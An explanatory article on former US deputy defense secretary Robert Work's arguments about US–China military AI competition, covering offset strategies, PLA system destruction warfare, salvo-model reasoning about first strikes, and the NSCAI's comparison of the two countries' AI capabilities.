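# Robert Work on US–China Military AI Competition and Chinese Ways of War

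## Who is Robert Work, and why does he call China the pacing competitor in AI?

Robert O. Work was US deputy secretary of defense, the second-ranking official in the Pentagon, from May 2014 to July 2017. He was later vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created as an advisory body. It published its final report in March 2021. Over those years he argued that China and Russia had caught up with the United States in precision weapons, the basis of American military superiority since the Cold War, and that the Pentagon needed AI to regain its lead. From 2018 he ranked China ahead of Russia as a rival. He calls China the "pacing competitor", meaning the rival whose progress sets the standard that American forces and technology have to meet.

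### From the Marines to the AI commission

Work began as a Marine artillery officer and retired as a colonel in 2001, after 27 years. He then joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank that had helped the Pentagon run wargames in the late 1990s against a "large peer competitor" modeled on a rising China. In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) see a continuity between those games and a 2014 study of robotic warfare that Work co-wrote. President Barack Obama made him under secretary of the Navy in 2009. He left in 2013 to run another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and returned to the Pentagon a year later as deputy secretary of defense.

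Only a minority shared his view of China at the time. Work and others complained to Gentile and colleagues that the Obama White House, which wanted friendlier relations with Beijing, refused until the end to let officials describe China as a possible adversary. The history by Gentile and colleagues relies heavily on interviews with Work and the people around him, so it is more reliable about that group's intentions than about its results.

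On 26 April 2017, near the end of his time in office, Work signed the memo that founded Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for applying AI to surveillance imagery. American drones were collecting more video than analysts could watch. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) created a team to automate part of that work for the campaign against the Islamic State. In it, Work told the team to deliver software in 90-day sprints and report directly to him. The Department of Defense said the team's immediate focus was 38 classes of objects.

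*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, credits the idea to Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, rather than Work. Work liked the proposal and asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, and Work approved the project.

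Work supplied authority and a longer-term purpose. Manson told The Wire China that Work had watched China study American weaknesses for a decade, and that he regarded AI as a stepping stone to autonomous weapons and command systems. Work included none of this in the memo, where he wrote only of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Maven's first users were special operators in Somalia, who found the software useless and disconnected it. The US command responsible for the Pacific took years to accept Maven, though by 2026 every American combatant command was using its software.

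Work argues for buying more AI, and buying it faster, and his board posts have given him a stake in Pentagon technology spending. He sits or has sat on the board of SparkCognition Government Systems, which sells AI to the military. *5 Questions on AI-Readiness for SGS Board Member Robert Work* (2022) is the company's interview with him about the NSCAI's recommendations. Amir Husain, founder of the parent company SparkCognition, had belonged to an AI task force that Work co-chaired at CNAS in 2018. Work also joined the board of the missile maker Raytheon and chaired that of Govini, a defense data company. These posts don't explain well where his views came from, since he was arguing the same case in government years before he took the SparkCognition seat.

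### Battle networks and the three offsets

Work's warnings about China start from a picture of modern war centered on the battle network, the linked sensors, command systems and weapons that a force uses to find, choose and strike targets. Work divides a battle network into four grids. The sensor grid observes the battlefield. The command grid interprets the sensor data, decides what to do and sends the orders. The effects grid carries out those orders with missiles, bombs or other means such as electronic jamming. The sustainment grid keeps the other three supplied and replaces losses.

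His standard example is Assault Breaker, an American program of the late Cold War. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies planned to attack Western Europe in successive waves of armor, and NATO needed a way to hit the later waves before they reached the front. In 1978 William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, told DARPA, its advanced research agency, to assemble the components. Work and Greg Grant, a former Pentagon aide, describe the result in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019). In the 1982 demonstration, an airborne radar called Pave Mover served as the sensor grid. A ground station served as the command grid, turning radar data into target locations and passing them to missile units in near-real time. Missiles carrying guided anti-tank submunitions were the effects grid, and no sustainment grid was tested.

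The guided munitions mattered as much as the links. Work explained to Manea (2018), in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, that Britain's air defenses in 1940 already had all four grids, but radar could only help the British mass their fighters in front of the German bombers, where the fighters fought at close range with unguided guns. A guided munition is a missile, bomb or shell that corrects its course towards its target, so it can be as accurate at its maximum range as at line of sight. Work believes that Assault Breaker persuaded the Soviet general staff that an invasion would probably fail, and so helped end the Cold War. That is hard to test because NATO never fought the Warsaw Pact, and the Iraqi army that American forces routed in 1991 was a much weaker opponent.

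Assault Breaker belonged to what Work calls the second of three American offset strategies. An offset strategy aims to cancel an opponent's military advantage by building a different one instead of matching it. In the 1950s, by Work's account, President Dwight Eisenhower learned that deterring an invasion of Western Europe would take about 90 infantry divisions, more than he thought the country could sustain in peacetime. His alternative, the First Offset, was to give a smaller army battlefield nuclear weapons.

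By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear arsenal, so a threat to use nuclear weapons early in a war was no longer credible. Perry and Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, turned to guided munitions and the networks that could direct them, an approach later named the Second Offset. Gentile and colleagues point out that advocates of a third offset made the most use of the numbered names, because a series of past successes helped win support for the new program.

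That program, the Third Offset, was largely Work's. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched it in November 2014. Work reasoned that China and Russia now had guided weapons and battle networks roughly equal to America's, at least near their own territory. He concluded that the United States should put machine learning into every grid of its battle networks and pair human commanders and crews with autonomous machines. He did not promise a lasting lead, telling Manea that there would be many "fast followers" because commercial companies were driving the technology and any competitor could get it. Gentile and colleagues credit the program with changing how the Pentagon thought about great-power rivalry, but could not say whether it had offset any Chinese or Russian capability.

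### The pacing claim of March 2018

Work used the word "pacing" before he applied it to AI. European-Security's *Deputy Secretary* reproduced his remarks at a Washington forum in October 2016, where he said, "The pacing competitors — not adversaries — are Russia and China". USNI News' *Officials* (2016) reported his reason: both had reached parity with the United States in areas from sensor networks to logistics. In March 2016, according to Pellerin's *Work* (2016), he told an audience that great-power competition was a route to stability and not a lead-up to war.

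On 15 March 2018, eight months after leaving the Pentagon, Work narrowed the claim to China and AI at a press briefing to launch the CNAS task force on AI. He said the task force would not approach the subject as an AI arms race, "but without question China is the pacing competitor in A.I. right now" (CNAS, 2018). He did not define an arms race, but he explained that, from a national security perspective, pacing meant economic competitiveness to him, which he called the "wellspring" of the United States' ability to compete in the 21st century.

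Work cited Eisenhower for this order of priorities, saying Eisenhower held that a country has to get its economy right before it worries about the security implications. Work's earlier remarks at the same briefing suggest a more specific reason. He said the technologies of the Second Offset had mostly come out of government laboratories, while the AI revolution was happening across American industry. If that is right, a country that falls behind commercially also loses the source of its military applications. Work added that China was on course to have the larger economy, and that Chinese national policy expected AI to raise output by 26 percent. He may have misattributed that figure. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later gave 26 percent as the high end of economic forecasts for China, with up to 15 percent for the United States,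 according to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

Work took the Space Race as his model for a national response. Washington had created a space agency, Lyndon Johnson had taken the lead in Congress, and a generation of scientists and engineers had gone into government service. Work wanted a similar effort for AI, with a national agency, a push from the White House, a caucus in Congress, a center of excellence in the Pentagon and incentives for students to enter the field. Husain added that the space program had taken 3 to 4.5 percent of the federal budget for about a decade.

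A reporter at the briefing pointed out one limit of the comparison with the Space Race, when there was no Apple and nobody was making iPhone components in China. Work replied that a national response takes leadership from the top, which did not address how entangled the two economies are. Another limit is that, as Work himself said, the United States could probably never build a two-decade lead in AI because the technology was available to everyone. The competition he described also has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon.

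Work's rejection of the term "arms race" is also debatable in its significance. Two months earlier, he had told Manea that the United States did not consider parity in conventional forces a good thing and wanted clear superiority for deterrence. A reader commenting on that interview objected that if rivals adopt the same technology just as fast, the result is "a new arms race". Journalists also used the phrase, as in The Week's *US at risk of losing AI arms race to China and Russia*, an article about Work's warnings. His distinction is sound when applied to methods, since he wanted effort to go first into talent, research and commerce rather than into matching Chinese weapons. It is weaker when applied to goals, because if both countries reject parity, each has reason to respond to every gain the other makes.

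### How the language hardened

In September 2020 Work told a defense conference that the Pentagon was not doing enough. He wanted it to adopt AI with the urgency that Admiral Hyman Rickover had brought to nuclear propulsion in the Navy, Breaking Defense's *We May Be Losing the Race for AI With China* (2020) reported. In March 2021 he told a House hearing that China would overtake the United States technologically within the next decade unless the Pentagon began setting clear goals for digital readiness that year, according to USNI News' *Panel* (2021).

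Work made his strongest version of the argument at a Pentagon briefing on 9 April 2021, where he presented the NSCAI's final report as the commission's vice chair. He said that American "technical predominance" was "under severe threat" for the first time since World War II, and with it the country's economic and military competitiveness. He said the United States should enter the competition with the single goal of winning it. He also called the rivalry "as much a values competition as it is a technological competition", arguing that authoritarian governments build technology that reflects how they rule and that China wanted AI to watch its population and suppress minorities.

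Work had already contrasted the values of democracies and autocracies in 2018, but then the issue was whether their armed forces would keep humans in control of weapons. By 2021 he had extended the contrast to whole societies and to the telecommunications equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold abroad. In the SparkCognition Government Systems interview, from early 2022, he described a contest between democracy and authoritarianism and called both China and Russia communist, though Russia had not been communist for three decades.

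The change comes partly from the setting, since in 2018 Work was starting an 18-month inquiry and in 2021 he was asking for money and reorganization, including about $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research and development. His economic argument and his deliberate pessimism stayed the same. Asked in 2018 whether the United States was ahead, he said he would never approach a competition that way and preferred to treat the two sides as even. In 2021 he said the country had to "run like you're losing", as a politician does, although his commission judged it to be ahead overall. His warnings are partly meant to move a slow bureaucracy, so reading them as measurements would be a mistake.

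Work did not call China a "pacing threat", the more hostile variant of his term, in any of these statements. At the April 2021 briefing he did not use the word "pacing" at all. The reader who objected to his 2018 interview used the phrase "pacing threats" when restating his argument.

Work has used nearly the same phrase about his own country. He and Grant wrote in their 2019 report for CNAS that the collapse of the Soviet Union "automatically made the United States the pacing strategic ...". Those planners then saw in the 1991 war against Iraq what they had to match. In 1993 President Jiang Zemin ordered the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". By this account, the PLA spent the 1990s measuring itself against its strongest rival and looking for technologies that would cancel that rival's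 advantages, as Work would later urge the Pentagon to do. Work told Manea that offsets "inevitably" make competitors react, and he and Grant describe the Chinese plan, with its five lines of effort, as a reaction to America's guided weapons.

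## How does Work think China plans to beat American forces?

Work gave his account of the Chinese plan in a talk at CNAS's annual conference in June 2018. As deputy secretary, he had asked how the United States could offset China's growing missile force. In the talk, he asked whether China was already offsetting the United States. In an interview at the conference with Muradian (2018), *CNAS' Work on China's Strategy to Offset US Military Advantages*, he conceded that he might have been wrong to speak of a third American offset, because the phrase implied that Washington was ahead and had time to choose its next advantage. In June 2019, he and Grant developed the talk into their CNAS report, which described a Chinese strategy with three phases and five lines of effort.

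### From inferiority to superiority

Work and Grant trace the strategy to the mid-1990s, when the PLA could not fight American forces on equal terms. In 1996 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, which the PLA could not stop or even track. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. The US government blamed wrong coordinates, but Chinese leaders did not believe that American battle networks could make such a mistake. Work and Grant think these humiliations pushed Chinese leaders to develop the strategy faster.

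While it was inferior, the PLA looked for ways to beat an enemy with better technology. At parity, its guided weapons and networks would roughly match America's, and it could hope to deter the United States from intervening near the Chinese coast. With superiority, it could push American forces back from the first island chain (Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines) to the second (which includes Guam) and beyond. Work told Muradian that China was already "very, very close" to parity.

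Technological parity would favor China over the United States because of geography. Grant told Manea (2025), in *Interview with Greg Grant*, that China could mass its whole force opposite Taiwan, while the United States would have to move its forces across the Pacific and crowd them into a few airfields and ports. The United States would therefore expect to be outnumbered and would need better technology to compensate.

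Work and Grant infer five Chinese lines of effort from what the PLA has bought since 1996: espionage combined with civil-military fusion (the sharing of technology between commercial companies and the armed forces), system destruction warfare, attacking effectively first, secret "assassin's mace" weapons, and leadership in AI. By their figures, Chinese defense spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015.

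Work thinks espionage helps China mainly by saving time. In Strategic Studies Quarterly's *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), an interview from October 2018, he cited a study by Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's former acquisition chief. Kendall found that China and the United States took about the same time to complete the development and production engineering of a new fighter. Work said stolen data had saved China time earlier, by shortening research and prototype engineering.

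An assassin's mace is a weapon the PLA expects to be decisive against the United States. Work thinks China displays some of these for deterrence, such as the DF-21 anti-ship ballistic missile with its range of over 800 miles, and hides others for the first day of a war. Asked for the worst surprise he could imagine, he suggested a defense that stopped 80 percent of American torpedoes, though he had no evidence that China possessed one. He acknowledged that the United States also displays some weapons and hides others. In the early 1980s it showed the Soviet Union its guided munitions and kept its stealth aircraft hidden. Military rivals normally keep such secrets, so China's secrecy is weak evidence of a distinctively Chinese plan.

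### How to defeat a battle network

Work regards system destruction warfare as the center of the Chinese strategy. It is the PLA's concept of winning by disabling the links and nodes of the enemy's battle network instead of destroying its forces one by one. He paraphrased the PLA's reasoning to Muradian as "If I can break apart the US battle network, then I will win".

Work expects attacks on three of the four grids. Against the sensor grid, China has anti-satellite weapons, radar jammers, and long-range missiles for shooting down radar aircraft. One of these missiles, the PL-17, has a range of perhaps 200 miles, and Work believes China designed it to hit those aircraft and the tankers that refuel American planes. Against the command grid, China can jam data links such as Link 16, which American ships and aircraft use to share the positions of targets. It can also feed in false data or trigger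 malicious code it planted in peacetime. Against the effects grid, it can strike carriers and airfields with missiles and attack the software inside American weapons.

That software worried Work more than the Pentagon's office networks, which had become harder to break into by 2018. He complained that the armed services would rather buy new platforms than secure the computers in old ones. As an example of the danger, he described a casino where a hacker got in through the thermometer in the lobby aquarium and copied the database of big gamblers. Work said American planners should assume China had a method for attacking every link, though he did not claim that all the attacks would succeed.

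The PLA's own publications describe the same kind of campaign. In Engstrom (2018), in *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a RAND study of Chinese military books, articles and policy papers, the targets fall into four types:

- the flow of information, including key data links
- essential capabilities such as command, reconnaissance and firepower
- the physical nodes that provide those capabilities
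- the timing of the enemy's cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation

Even a small attack can disrupt an enemy's timing. For example, if a missile launcher breaks down just before its orders arrive, the enemy has to notice the failure, find another launcher and start the cycle again. PLA writers concluded from the 1999 Kosovo war that a military can win by paralyzing its enemy rather than destroying it, since Yugoslavia lost although much of its army survived.

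A fleet that loses its network can no longer target distant ships with its missiles, because a ship's own radar cannot see surface targets far over the horizon. It relies on aircraft, satellites or other ships to locate them. Without the network, ships also get less warning of incoming missiles and cannot coordinate which ship intercepts which missile.

Work cites the naval tactician Wayne Hughes for the rule "attack effectively first". Hughes's salvo model subtracts the missiles a defender can stop from those an attacker can aim, then divides the remainder by the number of hits that disable a ship. In an invented example, two fleets have ten ships each. Each ship can aim four missiles and stop three, and two hits disable it. If both fleets fire at once, each faces 40 missiles and stops 30. The ten that get through disable five of its ships.

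If jamming halves the number of missiles one fleet can aim and the number it can intercept, that fleet fires only 20 useful missiles, and the other fleet can stop them all. The other fleet fires 40. The jammed fleet can intercept only 15 of these, so 25 get through, enough to disable all ten of its ships, even though all ten were afloat when the exchange began.

### Why it pays to fire first

The same model shows why Work thinks missile warfare rewards preemption. If one of two fully working fleets fires first, it disables five enemy ships before they launch. The remaining five can reply with only 20 missiles, all of which the first fleet can stop. Its next salvo ends the battle. Work told Strategic Studies Quarterly that early advantages "compound over time".

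He believes China has built its force around this principle. Ballistic missiles are cheaper than a first-class air force and harder to shoot down than aircraft or cruise missiles. They also give less warning, because an air offensive needs tankers, munitions and crews in place, whereas missile units can move to their launch points under cover of an exercise. China also tries to outrange American weapons so that it can hit part of a force before the rest can respond. In 2018 a treaty with Russia still barred the United States from having land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Washington left the treaty in August 2019, so it no longer protects that Chinese advantage.

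Work doubts that an American president would order a surprise attack on a nuclear power, so he expects China to strike first in a war with the United States. He also thinks the large advantage of striking first makes any crisis more dangerous.

His historical example is the battle of Okinawa in 1945, which he treats as the first contest of guided munitions in the western Pacific, with the kamikaze pilot as the guidance system. He told Muradian that Japan sent 2,800 kamikazes and that 14 percent got through the best naval defenses in the world, sinking 34 ships, damaging 368 and killing or wounding 10,000 sailors. He gave no source for these figures. By them, about 392 aircraft got through, roughly one for each ship hit, and about 8 percent of those ships sank.

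Okinawa shows that a defense can stop 86 percent of its attackers and still suffer terrible losses if there are enough of them. It is a poor guide to a single salvo, though, because the attacks came over nearly three months and the defenders could recover between them. Modern ballistic missiles look more dangerous than kamikazes, which were slow enough for fighters and guns to catch. But a kamikaze pilot could search for a ship and choose his own target, while a missile fired at a moving carrier from 800 miles away needs sensors and data links to guide it close, and the defender can attack those. The American fleet also stayed near Okinawa and won the battle, so the example doesn't support the idea that early losses make a force collapse.

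Work's claim that missile warfare favors the attacker depends on salvos being too large for defenses to stop. If each ship in the invented fleets could stop four missiles instead of three, firing first would gain nothing. The war in Ukraine also complicates the claim. Grant, who has spent two years visiting Ukrainian units, told Manea in November 2025 that drones now find and hit almost any force that gathers to attack. Precision weapons have made it very hard for either army to advance there. An invasion fleet crossing to Taiwan would also have to gather and move in the open, so the same weapons could work against China. The war supports Work's view of networks more directly. Grant said that each side at the front protects its own links between reconnaissance and strike and tries to break the enemy's. Ukrainian drone units now rank Russian drone pilots above air defenses as targets.

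### Intelligentized warfare

PLA writers divide modern war into stages. Mechanized warfare depended on the mobility, range and destructive power of platforms such as tanks and ships. Informatized warfare, which Work calls "informationalized", began to replace it in the 1990s and depends on networks, sensors and precision weapons. In the next stage, intelligentized warfare, militaries use AI and autonomy in every part of their operations.

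*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the research organization CNA, examined 52 articles that Chinese party, state and military outlets published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers did not define intelligent warfare, and those who did had not agreed on a definition. They broadly agreed that it would require data, algorithms and computing power. Most expected humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, while a minority thought the speed of war would eventually make that impossible.

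An attacker has to find a network's most important nodes, hit them, check the damage and choose new targets before the enemy reroutes its communications. The Chinese writers expect AI to shorten this cycle, and some think this will make first strikes easier, including preemptive ones. In a 2020 article for War on the Rocks, the analyst Michael Dahm described intelligentized warfare as an extension of existing PLA ideas. He wrote that American officers tend to look to AI for more lethal attacks, while Chinese strategists want to use it to dominate information systems and paralyze the opposing force. His reading supports Work's decision to treat AI and system destruction as parts of the same strategy.

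Work wants to use AI, in what he calls "algorithmic" warfare, as much for defense as for attack. In CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020), he proposed ways for AI to keep an American network working under attack. Sensors with onboard target recognition could send targets straight to the weapons, so the enemy would have no central processing station to destroy. Crewed or robotic units that lost contact with headquarters could carry on within limits their commander had set. He wrote that these functions would give the network "a measure of hardening and self-healing".

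The same principle already works in Ukraine, on a much smaller scale than a self-repairing network across an ocean. Jamming has brought down thousands of drones there, and engineers have responded with software that runs on the drone. The pilot taps a target on the screen and the drone guides itself through the last part of its flight, so jamming the link no longer protects the target.

More AI also gives an enemy more to attack. The Chinese writers worry that intelligent systems depend on electricity, networks and command centers, and that corrupted data could defeat them. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, observes that decision aids increasingly determine which targets and options appear on a commander's screen before any human judgment. An attacker who tampered with such a tool could mislead the commander without cutting any network links.

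Work thinks China also plans to use AI to move from parity to superiority. In June 2018 he said Chinese leaders thought AI would let them "bound over" the United States, and in October he said they meant to "vault ahead" by concentrating on applications. He based this on the American experience with guided munitions. The United States had them first and kept the advantage for about 20 years, and he thinks China wants to be first with AI.

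This is hard to reconcile with his view that AI spreads too quickly for anyone to hold a two-decade lead. His 2020 paper said the first nation to master human-machine teaming would gain a "multi-decade advantage in battle." Both claims can be true only if algorithms are easy to copy but the training and organization needed to use them are not. That is plausible, but it would make China's path to superiority harder than the word "vault" implies.

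### How well does the evidence fit?

Strong evidence supports Work's account of system destruction warfare. Engstrom found the concept throughout PLA textbooks, journals and official policy papers, and the US Joint Staff reached a similar conclusion. Its analysts reported that authoritative PLA doctrine treats system attack as China's "basic operational method", according to OODA Loop's *What You Should Know About China's Destruction Warfare Doctrine*.

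However, Engstrom warned in 2018 that many of the systems described in these writings were aspirational, and that the PLA assembles its "operational systems" for a particular war instead of keeping them ready in peacetime. He also thought that a force still completing its mechanization might be wary of risky leaps, which counts against Work's prediction about AI. China's defense ministry declared mechanization "basically achieved" in 2020, so that reason for caution has weakened.

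Wuthnow (2026), in *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA*, a briefing for senior American enlisted leaders, judged that by June 2026 the PLA was in a stronger position to wage system destruction warfare, with the ideas, organization and technology in place. He thought the PLA's main limits were in its people. Corruption persists, commanders micromanage, and units have to reach decisions by consensus. Only 56 percent of the senior officers in his 2021 sample had held a joint post in the previous decade, even by a generous definition. A PLA network might therefore perform poorly if American attacks cut its commanders off from one another. Wuthnow also expects many Chinese capabilities to weaken with distance from the mainland. This would matter little in a war over Taiwan, but it is a serious problem for the superiority phase, when the PLA would have to fight out to Guam and beyond.

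Chinese sources on AI partly support Work's view and partly contradict it. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* records that General Liu Guozhi called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, and several writers in the CNA study said much the same. Yet the Chinese experts CSET surveyed generally thought American military AI was better than China's, and many feared unintended escalation. China's 2019 defense white paper, quoted in Kania (2020), also warned of a "growing technological generation gap". Chinese leaders may be pursuing AI as much because they fear falling further behind as because they are confident they can get ahead.

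The most serious objection to Work's account is that he has assembled a single plan from scattered investments. He and Grant concede much of this, writing that Chinese strategists "do not explicitly describe their aims in this manner" and asking readers only to consider the possibility of a deliberate offset strategy. Work told Muradian that "you can kind of see it" in Chinese spending, training and weapons. Some of his inferences are weak. For example, Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready for military action by 2020, and Work concluded that Chinese leaders expected parity by then because he assumed Xi would not give such an order to an inferior force.

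Not all of China's purchases fit an offset strategy either. *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?*, a 2019 review in The Diplomat, pointed out that China had also bought aircraft carriers and developed stealth fighters, which look more like copying the United States than offsetting it. It also described AI as a recent addition to the list, so AI can't have belonged to a plan from the 1990s.

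Most of the facts can be explained without a master plan. PLA planners preparing for high-technology war, with the United States as their strongest likely opponent, would steal designs, build missiles, study how to break networks, and keep secrets anyway. Whether China has a long-term plan matters most for the superiority phase. If it does, Work is right to expect a push far into the Pacific, but if China has mainly been reacting to American power, it might settle for keeping American forces away from Taiwan. Work has good evidence for China's methods but much less that it aims to push that far.

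### Work's remedies

Work's military remedies don't depend on the master plan, because American networks need protection either way. He puts training first, and wants every exercise to include an opposing force that tries to take down American networks. American units practiced against similar mock enemies in the 1980s at the Army's National Training Center, the Air Force's Red Flag and the Navy's Top Gun. China has less reason to attack the networks if units can fight through such an attack. If units can't, he told Muradian, the Pentagon has to "think of a different way to do business".

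An October 2020 wargame suggests how much such practice was needed. CNAS's *Confronting Chaos* (2021) reports that General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Pentagon's new warfighting concept had "failed miserably" and that the team playing the enemy "ran rings around" the American side.

Work also wants platforms that are harder to knock out. He welcomed the cancellation of a replacement for JSTARS, the large radar aircraft that grew out of Assault Breaker, and wanted the Pentagon to do the same with AWACS, its airborne warning and control aircraft. Distributed crewed and uncrewed systems would take over their work, so that no single loss would blind the force. In his 2020 paper, he also proposed submarines and stealthy units that could operate within range of Chinese missiles, several alternative routes for data, and training for periods without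 contact with headquarters.

For longer range, he pointed to a Tomahawk missile that could hit ships, an extended-range version of the air-launched JASSM, and hypersonic weapons. Grant recalled in 2025 that Work considered hypersonic missiles too expensive to buy in large numbers and also pressed for cheap autonomous weapons. In a crisis, dispersed forces that can survive a first salvo give China less reason to fire one, but long-range weapons aimed at its launchers and networks give it more reason to fire early because they threaten its ability to reply.

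The defense analyst Chris Dougherty would rely less on keeping the network running. In a report for CNAS (2021), he proposed that American forces aim for "degradation dominance", which means fighting well enough with damaged systems while doing comparable damage to China's. He thought China's centralized command would handle the confusion worse. Work also asks units to train without communications, but he expects AI to keep most of the network running. If the AI proves easier to fool or jam than he hopes, the ability to fight without it will matter more.

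## Was Work right that the United States could lose its lead?

Between 2018 and 2021 Work warned that China might overtake the United States in AI as a whole, but he never said that it had. His descriptions of the gap between the two countries are hard to reconcile. In late 2026 American companies still had the best models and far more computing power, though their lead in models was only months.

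### His judgments from 2018 to 2021

In March 2018, a reporter asked Work whether Steven Walker, the head of DARPA, was right that the United States still led (CNAS, *Transcript*, 2018). Work declined to say who was ahead.

Work was more forthcoming at CNAS's annual conference that June. He told Muradian that he didn't think the United States was behind "yet", but that its lead was shrinking. In the same interview he called China a technological competitor "every bit as good as us", which is hard to reconcile with the United States having a lead. Breaking Defense's *US Must Hustle On Hypersonics, EW, AI* (2018) reports that he thought the outcome on AI was "too close to call". He believed the United States was already well behind in three areas: control of the radio spectrum, network security, and the security of the computers inside its weapons.

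In October 2018 Work told Strategic Studies Quarterly that China had reached "broad parity" in computer vision, machine learning and natural language processing (software that handles human language). He gave no test results for this. He also said it was hard to tell who was ahead, because AI is inside command systems and weapons, where satellites cannot count it as they counted Soviet forces.

Work was measuring China against its own national AI plan, which its State Council issued in July 2017. In April 2018 remarks reproduced in CNAS's *Making the Case for an ‘Artificial Intelligence Agency’* (2018), he had summed up the plan's goals as catching the United States by 2020, surpassing it by 2025 and leading the world in 2030. The plan is worded less bluntly and calls for keeping pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, leading in some technologies by 2025, and becoming the main center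 of AI innovation by 2030.

Work grew more pessimistic over the next two years. FedScoop's *Former DOD No. 2 on AI* reported that in 2019 he told a defense conference he had a "nagging feeling" that the United States was "losing ground to our competitors". In September 2020 he said it might be losing the race because it lacked urgency. But in April 2021, when he presented the NSCAI's final report, he said the United States was ahead overall.

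The estimates he passed on from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the NSCAI, varied just as much. In March 2018 Work reported that Schmidt had once thought the United States was five years ahead and now thought it would be lucky to be one year ahead. The figure was six months that June and about two years by April 2021. It is more likely that these were impressions, and that nobody had a good way to measure the gap, than that the American lead quadrupled in that time.

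### The two-year warning

Some reports credit Work with the more specific prediction that the United States would lose its military technology edge to China within two years. The source is a USNI News story reproduced in War News Updates' *Is The U.S. At Risk Of Losing Its Military Technology Edge* (2018). The story's headline attributed the warning to Work alone, but its first sentence also attributed it to General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Both men had spoken at the June 2018 conference.

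It was Selva who said "we will lose our technological superiority in 2020" if the United States sat back and didn't react, according to the Department of Defense's *U.S. Must Act Now to Maintain Military Technological Advantage, Vice Chairman Says* (2018). He then listed long-range strike, AI and hypersonic weapons as areas where the Pentagon was already responding. Work's view was similar, since he thought Chinese leaders expected to reach technological parity by 2020. But the two-year forecast in the headline omits Selva's condition and is attributed to the wrong person.

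### The AI stack

At the April 2021 briefing, one reporter took Work to mean that China was "way ahead". Work corrected him and explained how the NSCAI had made its comparison. The commission treated AI as a "stack" of six components: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications, and integration, which is the ability to combine the other five for national advantage.

According to the transcript published by Rev, the commission put the United States ahead in algorithms and in talent, because it attracted the best people from around the world. The United States and its allies also had better hardware. China was ahead in applications. It also led in data, because it had a great deal of it and fewer privacy rules, and in integration, because it had a coherent national strategy.

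A simple count gives a tie, but Work reached his verdict by giving more weight to talent, hardware and algorithms, which he called "so central and important to the stack". He didn't elaborate, but nobody can build an application without these three, and a country that has them can still improve its organization later. He also took China's goal of leading the world by 2030 as an admission that it didn't lead yet.

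The weighting is less convincing for war than for the economy. A commander can't use an algorithm that never leaves the laboratory, and Work said in 2018 that China meant to leap ahead through applications. He also thought all three American advantages were fragile. Bad immigration policy could drive talent away, and China might catch up in algorithms within five to ten years. On hardware, he said the United States was "100 miles away" from going from two generations ahead to two behind, because China might seize Taiwan and its chip factories.

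Work's overall judgments in 2018 and 2021 are compatible, because China could match the United States in three fields of software while the United States still led in chips and people. His judgments about algorithms are harder to reconcile. If China had matched the United States in machine learning by October 2018, it should not have needed another five to ten years to catch up in 2021. Perhaps Work meant in 2018 that Chinese engineers could use known methods equally well, while the commission was asking who invented better ones. Otherwise his 2018 claim was too strong. The 2021 judgment deserves more trust because 15 commissioners reached it after two years of work, whereas he gave the 2018 one in an interview.

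### Forecast or motivation?

Work told Strategic Studies Quarterly to remember politicians' advice to "always assume you are losing the race". This is a rule for motivating effort, so it doesn't show how large the gap between the United States and China actually is.

Work warned the House in March 2021 that China would pull ahead within a decade. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) warned that the American armed forces could lose their technical advantage in the same period unless they adopted AI faster. Neither forecast has reached its deadline. Both were also conditional, so an American lead in 2026 might mean that they were wrong or that the country acted on them.

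A planner who follows this rule and always assumes he is losing will find it harder to tell where he is really behind, and so where more money would do the most good. The stack comparison is more useful for that. For example, it suggests that in 2021 the Pentagon had more to gain from putting existing algorithms to use than from inventing new ones.

### His remedies and what became of them

In 2021 Work argued that leaders had to set a direction for AI, give more money to the agencies that followed it and penalize the rest, rather than call AI important and let every agency decide what that meant. As deputy secretary he had managed to shift about $20 billion into advanced weapons and technology in 2016 and 2017, but he told Muradian this wasn't enough in a $3 trillion defense program.

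In September 2020 Work wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had created in 2018, to have power over military AI similar to what Admiral Rickover had over nuclear ships. Congress had promoted Rickover over more traditional admirals, and his office set strict technical standards for the ships and their crews. The center would set the standards for how AI programs fit together and decide which ones could draw on an annual fund worth 1 percent of the defense budget, or about $7 billion. Work admitted to Breaking Defense that all of the services would fight the idea.

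He also suggested that the United States consider copying China's Strategic Support Force, which combined space, cyber, electronic and information warfare. China dissolved that force in April 2024.

By April 2021 Work had dropped the Rickover model and endorsed the NSCAI's plan. When a reporter reminded him of the model, he said such questions made him think, "God, did I really say that?" Besides the $8 billion a year for AI research and development, the commission wanted a steering committee of senior defense and intelligence officials. It also wanted the armed forces to be "AI ready" by 2025, with shared digital infrastructure, a trained workforce and new warfighting concepts. Work insisted that the recommendations would have their full effect only if they were carried out together.

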